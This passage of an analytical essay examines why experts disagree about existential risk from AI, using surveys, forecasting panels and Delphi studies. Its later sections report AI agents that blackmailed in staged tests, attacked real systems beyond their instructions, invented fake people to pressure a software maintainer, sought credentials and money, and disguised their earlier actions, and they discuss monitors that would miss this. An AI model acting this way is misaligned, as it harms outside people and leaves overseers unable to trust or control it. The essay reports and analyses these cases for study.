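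That kind of compromise is harder to reach about AI. Two psychologists can both be partly right if an effect appears in some situations but not others, whereas a forecast of extinction by 2100 is either true or false, although the causes behind it can be more mixed. The people debating AI did make some similar progress. They found that they mostly agreed about how capable AI would become this century and disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

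Psychologists can also run the decisive experiment. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a collaboration that used AI to help with a dispute about how strongly members of a minority stand out in a crowd. Researchers can settle much of that question by showing people pictures and recording their answers. Philip Tetlock, who helped run both AI risk experiments, is a co-author.

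AI could help in the same way with disputes about its own risks, for example by suggesting hundreds of possible cruxes and checking whether each side's probabilities are consistent. Using it this way would be slightly awkward, since the companies that make the best models have a stake in the answer. Even if AI helped find a test, somebody would still have to be able to run it.

Opponents can agree on a test that misses the main point of their dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. The paper warns that researchers who insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing something peripheral. The METR question has a similar weakness. Both camps could forecast the answer and check it by 2030, but the question is about what AI systems can do, and much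 of the disagreement is about what far more capable systems would want.

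## Whether surveys show experts on AI risk drawing together

The two debate experiments together involved fewer than 200 people, all willing to argue about AI for weeks. Surveys reach thousands of researchers who would not agree to do that. Organisers can also track changes in opinion by repeating the same questions every few years.

To find out whether experts are drawing together, we have to look at the spread of their answers, because the average can change without any convergence. If every researcher doubled their estimate of the risk, the average would double, but so would the gap in percentage points between any two researchers.

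### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has the longest survey record. It surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences, and since 2022 it has asked them how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, when the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised the results.

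| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | Median risk | Machines as likely as not to beat people at every task by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (for "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

A small shift in opinion was enough to double the median risk, from 5% to 10%, between the last two rounds. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps between those two values. Across the three versions of the question in 2023, about 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did. The median becomes 10% once that share passes half, so four or five researchers in every hundred could double it by changing their answers. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

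Between 2022 and 2023, opinion had moved the other way on a related question, about how advanced AI would turn out for humanity in the long run. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. It fell even though ChatGPT came out that year and the same researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level machines by 13 years.

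The answers are still very far apart. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers from 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. In the 2024 round, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* by the political commentator Hanania. In odds, those two figures differ by a factor of 33. That gap is smaller than the factor of 208 between the two camps in the debate experiment, but it leaves out the half of the researchers who gave more extreme answers.

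Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the chance by several orders of magnitude. The surveys give this reply some support. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The figure rose to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. This is the surveys' clearest movement towards a shared view, though it is still well short of a consensus. In 2024, the researchers split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop: 34% would feel most optimistic with faster progress, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current speed.

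### The researchers who didn't answer

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the latest round of its survey didn't take part. When the response rate was still 15%, a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and their answers would have been different.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few left when the subject came up. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, because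 they had no cause to promote and their median estimate was also 5%.

This last check makes it very unlikely that the result arose because worried researchers were more willing to take part. It is weaker evidence about researchers who refuse on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, and two of the twelve who replied objected partly to the consequences of such research. Twelve replies are too few to support any estimate.

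If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 51% of respondents who gave such answers in 2024 would correspond to about 34% of all the researchers invited. The median would drop back below 10%, but about a third of them would still put the risk at 10% or more.

Some biases run in the opposite direction. People who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did gave higher estimates than other respondents. Women also responded less often and expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited.

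The survey funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have both long supported work on AI risk. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please funders because funding is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. That seems fair. The questions and the anonymised answers from 2023 are also public.

### Who counts as an expert

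Even if everyone responded, the surveys would only measure the opinions of people who publish at these conferences. Researchers at the leading AI companies are the people who have seen the most advanced systems, but Portfolio reports that they are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less of their work there.

Interviews fill this gap only partly. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research filmed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* quotes two of them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. Members of safety teams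 are over-represented, and the people who agreed to be interviewed were mostly those who had something to say.

A self-selected audience can give very different estimates from those of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that used almost the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The Harvard organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question and asked it more than two years later, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who go to an evening event on AI and extinction are already worried about it.

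Other groups of specialists have been less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, a field that includes the systems behind today's chatbots. Only 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who gave this a 5% chance might have agreed or disagreed, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

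*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also notes that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. This could bias estimates of risk in either direction. Researchers who expect AI to be very powerful have more reason to fear it, but they may also have joined the field because they expected it to do good.

### What the questions measured

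AI Impacts gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, and the results show how much the wording matters. One version asks how likely AI advances are to cause human extinction or disempowerment in any way. Another asks only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. But in 2023 the median estimate was 10% for the second and 5% for the first, probably because naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine.

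The difference looks smaller in the full answers, where 51% of people asked about the special case said 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked about the general one. This four-point gap is about as large as the whole change in opinion between 2023 and 2024.

The effect is much larger for dates. In 2023 the researchers expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round. The estimated time until human-level machines also doubled, from 17 years to 34, when people named a probability for a given year instead of a year for a given probability.

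Researchers may not have had extinction in mind. AI Impacts concedes that "severe disempowerment" is broad, that some people mentioned other disasters in their comments, and that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the totals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-response question, according to Portfolio. That survey had a 4% response rate, and a person can put a risk at 10% while worrying more about something else. Still, a headline saying that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction is inaccurate.

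Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports some critics' complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Another suspicion is that people who say 5% mean something far smaller, because the public gave much lower estimates when answering in odds than in percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number.

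### A panel that answers repeatedly

Each AI Impacts survey reaches a somewhat different set of people, so a change in the median could come from a change in who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the debate experiments, avoids this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same experts and superforecasters answer new batches of questions over several years.

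The panel shows some convergence. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's expected impact fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points on a ten-point scale, but it was tiny to begin with. The scale also doesn't separate good effects from bad ones. If one person gave AI a high score because they expected it to cure most diseases, and another because they expected it to kill everyone, the panel would record them as agreeing.

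Both camps could also accept the typical forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert on the panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will spread the way electricity did, would have little reason to object to that.

The panel's results on how fast AI will improve are easy to misread. The institute described several scenarios for 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that each was closest to the truth. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but someone who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after the blogger titotal and others pointed out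 the problem, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

Panellists also drew opposite conclusions from the same event, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. When Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, forecasters who expected early government restrictions on AI took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later restrictions argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action. More news of this kind wouldn't necessarily bring the two groups together.

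Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November, people who already feared an AI takeover had gone from alarm to near panic. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, wrote that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. The magazine calls this view an outlier even among the concerned, but adds that some sceptical observers have partly changed their minds. If both camps are becoming more worried, the gap between their percentages could well be widening, as it would at first under Bayes' rule.

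### A one-in-five chance of catastrophe by 2030

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of themselves. Among the most severe risks, competition between AI developers came next, at 16.6%. If the risks were independent, and 18 of them had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 89%.

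In its ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel reportedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times the panel's 2030 figure for catastrophe.

Most of this difference probably comes from how "catastrophe" was defined. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. In the institute's persuasion tournament, by contrast, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people today.

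The history of war suggests how much a higher threshold might lower the estimate. Wars become roughly three and a half times rarer with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Going from one million deaths to 800 million is almost three tenfold steps, so if AI disasters followed the same pattern, a 21.5% chance of the smaller disaster would imply about a 0.6% chance of the larger one, which is only twice the panel's figure. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow this pattern, but the calculation shows that the same person could give both answers without contradiction.

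Two other features push the Delphi figures up. They are for a scenario in which nobody takes further measures specific to AI, whereas an ordinary forecast allows for the chance that somebody will. When the experts assumed practical safety measures were in place, they put only five of the 24 risks above 10%, though all 24 were still above 5%. The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, the mean was three times the median.

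The 24 risks can't simply be added together either, because they overlap. An AI system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures are expert beliefs, not real-world frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. A government could reasonably use the study to decide which risks to look at first, but it would be a mistake to read it as 272 experts predicting a million deaths.

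The average ratings from a Delphi study don't show whether the experts converged, even though the method is well suited to observing this because experts see each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The published margin for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how precisely the study estimates the average. If half of the 272 experts had said 0% and the other half 43%, the average would have been the same and the margin even narrower. The right test is to compare the spread of ratings in the first round with the spread in the last, which is possible because Saeri and colleagues have put their data online.

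A smaller spread of answers in the last round still wouldn't prove that the experts had learned anything. Some may have changed their answers because they had misunderstood a definition, a problem the method is meant to correct, and others because they felt uncomfortable being so far from everyone else, even anonymously.

### What divides the camps

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. But 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the first cluster must have included plenty of people who didn't dismiss the subject.

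Many of the experts were unfamiliar with the basic arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a standard argument for expecting AI systems to seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that better explanations would help.

Unfamiliarity with AI risk might make researchers sceptical, but the cause could run the other way, since people who find a theory implausible don't usually learn its vocabulary. The debate experiment is a better test because its sceptics studied the subject at length, and their estimates hardly changed. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers have never taken a position on AI risk, but not why well-informed people disagree.

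Koçak and colleagues found that the camps disagree most about cause and effect. Field's two clusters fit that finding, since it is a causal question whether people can keep control of a system more capable than they are. Surveys record opinions on that question without testing them.

Researchers don't even agree on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% of respondents thought it was already here, while another 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but disagreement on this scale is unlikely to be due to chance.

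Agreement about institutions is easier to find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything to do with AI in 2035, but agreed that governments were failing to keep up with it.

### Whether the percentages mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that it isn't worth asking for a probability of extinction, as all these surveys do, because no valid method can produce one. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting earlier crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from the physics of orbits and a count of craters. AI has caused no extinctions to count, and there is no theory for predicting how a superhuman system would behave. Forecasters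 are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to impose burdens on people because of somebody else's hunch.

They don't accept that superforecasters' records solve the problem. Those records come from questions where the probabilities were mostly moderate, and the usual scoring rule, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, barely penalizes mistakes about very small ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to events that really have a chance of one in 10,000. That estimate is 100 times too high, but the error adds only about a twenty-fifth as much to the average penalty as saying 55% for a fair coin. A person could therefore have an excellent record and still be very bad at judging rare disasters.

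Forecasters have a track record on how fast AI improves. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, but the persuasion tournament ranked experts and superforecasters in the same order. This record is a reason to trust superforecasters less on AI timelines. Predicting that a model will pass a test is a different skill from predicting what a society will do with the model, so doing well at the first doesn't make the heads of AI companies authorities on extinction.

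AI Impacts agrees that the guesses aren't reliable forecasts but defends asking for them. The surveys disprove a claim people used to make, that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk. If true, that would have been a good reason for the public to relax. This defence holds even if every individual number is nonsense, because it depends only on a large share of researchers considering the risk more than negligible.

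The second defence is that governments can't avoid guessing. A decision to leave a technology alone also depends on a guess about how dangerous it is, and AI Impacts prefers the open guesses of many informed people to the hidden guess of one official. That is right, but the official still doesn't know whether to use 1% or 25%, the answers of researchers at the two quartiles. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that make sense across the whole range. Many safety measures do, such as requiring companies to report accidents, but a ban on building superhuman AI probably doesn't.

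Another approach is to forecast several trends instead of asking for a single number. In *Future Indices* (2020), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed starting with a few broad scenarios and working out which measurable trends would lead towards each. Forecasters then predict those trends over the next few months or years. Policymakers can use shifts in the forecasts to see which scenario the world seems to be approaching, and they can check the forecasters' accuracy along the way.

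This suits questions such as how much of its own research an AI company automates. It is harder to apply to extinction, because people have to agree on which trends lead to extinction. In the debate experiment, even the best indicator the two camps found would have closed only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

### Asking the machines

Language models are the one group of respondents that does agree. In November 2026 Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each at every setting. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models' answers were closer together than older models' answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Loss of control was listed as the most likely cause in 88%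 of answers.

Agreement from a second model adds little independent evidence, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably included the expert surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk points out that the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the companies' later training.

Kauk leaves open whether the more capable models give higher estimates because they have information about their own abilities. Researchers could test this by training models on text that leaves out the published estimates. Until someone does, the main concern is how the models' answers affect people. Anyone who asks a few chatbots about the risk will get roughly the same figure from each and may conclude that experts agree on it. AI researchers use these models too, and if they consult them before filling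 in the next survey, their answers could cluster around 10% even if no one has learned anything new about the danger.

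## What the behaviour of real AI systems has settled

By December 2026, researchers had settled some questions in the dispute over AI risk, and narrowed others, by watching what AI systems do and what people do with them. These observations had helped least with the question that divides the camps most, which is how systems with far greater capabilities would behave.

### Agents on the internet

People who wrote about AI risk used to argue over whether anyone would build AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), connect them to the internet, or let them run without a person approving each step. Cotra (2026) points out in *Science and speculation* that everyone now knows companies do all three.

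These answers are about human caution, so they matter most to people whose low estimates relied on it. Suppose someone once thought that advanced AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if people connected it to the internet and none if they didn't, and that there was a 50% chance people would connect it. Their estimate was 5% and should now be 10%. Someone whose estimate was low because they doubted that machines would ever be capable enough has no reason to change it.

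### Models that deceive people and exceed their instructions

The behaviour of real systems has also settled whether models would deceive people or go beyond their instructions. The early evidence came from staged tests. In a 2025 study of 16 models, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), and several later models never attempted blackmail in the same test. A sceptic could fairly say the testers had invited the blackmail.

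That reply works less well for behaviour that nobody staged. Anthropic describes a case in which a volunteer who maintained free software rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Exame reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while producing demonstrations of how to use web pages, found a page about an unsolved murder, made up a tip and sent it to the police, where it went to the spam folder. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms.

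The most serious cases came from tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In 2026, models from several companies attacked real systems during these tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the causes differed. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, while earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately switched on internet access.

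Anthropic reported four incidents of its own, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In all four, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access. In the worst, Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In a third, an internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it worked out that they were real.

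AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test across several models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

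### Bad goals or careless testing

Some people blame the incidents mainly on the testers. The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI ran its agents with no network restrictions, and Martin thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* stressed that the models had been prompted to hack something, and wondered whether the disclosure was partly marketing.

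Anthropic at first said much the same. In its July report, it treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, and it told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). On 9 September it withdrew this reading and said the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also admitted that it shouldn't have drawn strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. The reversal is fairly good evidence against the first explanation, because a company about to sell shares to the public would have preferred to keep it.

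Experiments in which researchers replayed the incidents did most to change the picture. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, carried out AISI's version:

1. They took the record of AISI's worst run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.
2. They had the model's work so far condensed into a summary, as happens routinely in long tasks.
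3. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
4. They either let the model continue, with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet, or asked it whether an attack would do harm.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

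Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who used such assistants would have had the same file. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should sometimes have produced errors in the other direction. However, the researchers knew the maintainer was real, and people find it harder to notice a bad argument for a conclusion they know is right.

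A better objection is that the replays really were simulations, so a model that said so was correct, and its behaviour may not show what it would do to real people. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. They still advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because the model in the original incident wrongly said it was in a simulation.

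The same problem makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. In Anthropic's replica of its own worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a separate replay of AISI's incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic thinks changes in training explain some of the improvement. AISI suspects that part of it, at least for the newest model, comes from the model recognising alignment tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as the main disagreement between the two. If AISI is right, some of the improvement could disappear outside tests.

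Bad testing and bad behaviour can both help explain the incidents. Poor isolation explains how the models reached outsiders, and something in their training explains why the models attacked them. Anthropic accepts both explanations. It says that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and that Claude should behave well even when isolation fails.

None of this shows that a model had goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign of any beyond the assigned task, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to finish the tasks they had been given. No agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. A sceptic can reasonably call the models' behaviour a reliability fault in a tool.

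The instrumental convergence thesis never required a strange final goal, since resources help with almost any goal. In one exercise, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for payment services, looked for cryptocurrency and opened accounts under false names, all to retrieve one piece of data. This is a small example of the mechanism that researchers worried about AI risk had predicted. It doesn't show that a model would try to keep such resources after finishing the task, or would resist people who tried to take them away.

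In an analysis of other hacking tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that cheating didn't clearly increase or decrease with capability. It concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Better training might therefore fix the problem, but companies can't expect greater capability alone to fix it.

### Whether people can keep control

People kept control in all these incidents, though not always comfortably. Anthropic's tests suggest that its new live monitors would reliably catch such behaviour, and that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as not real.

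The evidence on whether AI could defeat human resistance is mixed too. One careful maintainer stopped the attack in AISI's test, which fits LeCun's view that ordinary defences will adapt. But AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases, because it depended on somebody being vigilant, and fifteen systems installed the package from Anthropic's test. Neither outcome is much evidence about how a contest between humanity and a superhuman system would go.

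In October 2026 METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions.

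Sceptics can cite this judgement as independent reviewers finding the risk low, and concerned people can reply that it relies on limited capability, which won't last. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and, if it is able to, a 30% chance of trying and getting past the safeguards. The risk is 0.3%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to, the risk is 15%, even though that model behaves no worse and the safeguards are just as good.

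### How fast capability is growing

The evidence has mostly gone against sceptics who expected AI capabilities to level off. An AI model has refuted a hypothesis in computer science that had stood for 27 years, and AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Experts still disagree about how fast progress will be and whether it will extend to work that is harder to check than mathematics or code.

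AI's effect on developers' speed is difficult to measure because AI changes during the measurement. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Sceptics of AI hype quoted the result widely.

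METR then tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, but the design no longer worked. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that developers were so reluctant to do their normal work without AI that some dropped out and others changed which tasks they worked on. This can badly distort the result. Suppose a developer's tasks each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts half of them to two hours but makes no difference to the rest. Overall, AI saves 40% of the developer's time. But if the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, to avoid having to do them without it, the trial will show no time saved.

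The first trial was sound, and its result was probably right for the developers and tools it studied. But hardly anyone still used those tools a year later, so by then the trial was weaker evidence about current AI.

In November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It used different evidence, gathered over about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

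Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, and METR's own staff disagreed on some points. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a public response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

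### The crux that sceptics and concerned people shared

The best crux from the 2023 debate experiment was whether testers such as METR would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. As of early December 2026, nobody has formally resolved it.

Parts of this scenario look closer to happening than they did. Mythos 5 looked for money, obtained accounts and used an anonymity network to get around restrictions. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In the worst run, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody publicly questioned its code. But none of these agents is known to have copied itself to another machine, and AISI had no trouble shutting them down.

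METR has also begun to study the wider danger directly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This question is related, but a finding about agents inside companies wouldn't by itself resolve the crux. In October, METR judged that the July models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, which suggests that a formal answer would still have been no then.

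The median sceptic gave a yes a 1% chance, which now looks too low, with four years still to go. But even a formal yes would have raised that sceptic's estimate of the risk to only 1%, leaving the two camps far apart.

### Who changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many leading AI researchers, publicly changed his mind about how soon advanced AI will arrive. His *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) argued for a slower timeline, and early in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* that on 13 November Patel said AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expects it to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was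 AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

In an October interview quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), Patel described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel said the employee had inside information but wouldn't reveal it, so listeners can only guess how much the employee knows.

Patel also thinks that an AI takeover is "very plausible" if large numbers of much smarter systems are as willing as today's to falsify evidence and attack other institutions. He is extrapolating from the incidents, and a sceptic can accept the facts about them but reject the extrapolation.

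People who were already concerned have had to revise their forecasts too. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected AI to speed up research substantially. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

Company leaders' public requests changed more clearly than their beliefs. In August more than 1,100 technology workers signed a letter urging the US government to support international tools for managing the pace of AI development. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. On 12 September he called on the industry to slow down. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted regulation and independent testing, and that OpenAI had recently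 paused training of its most advanced models.

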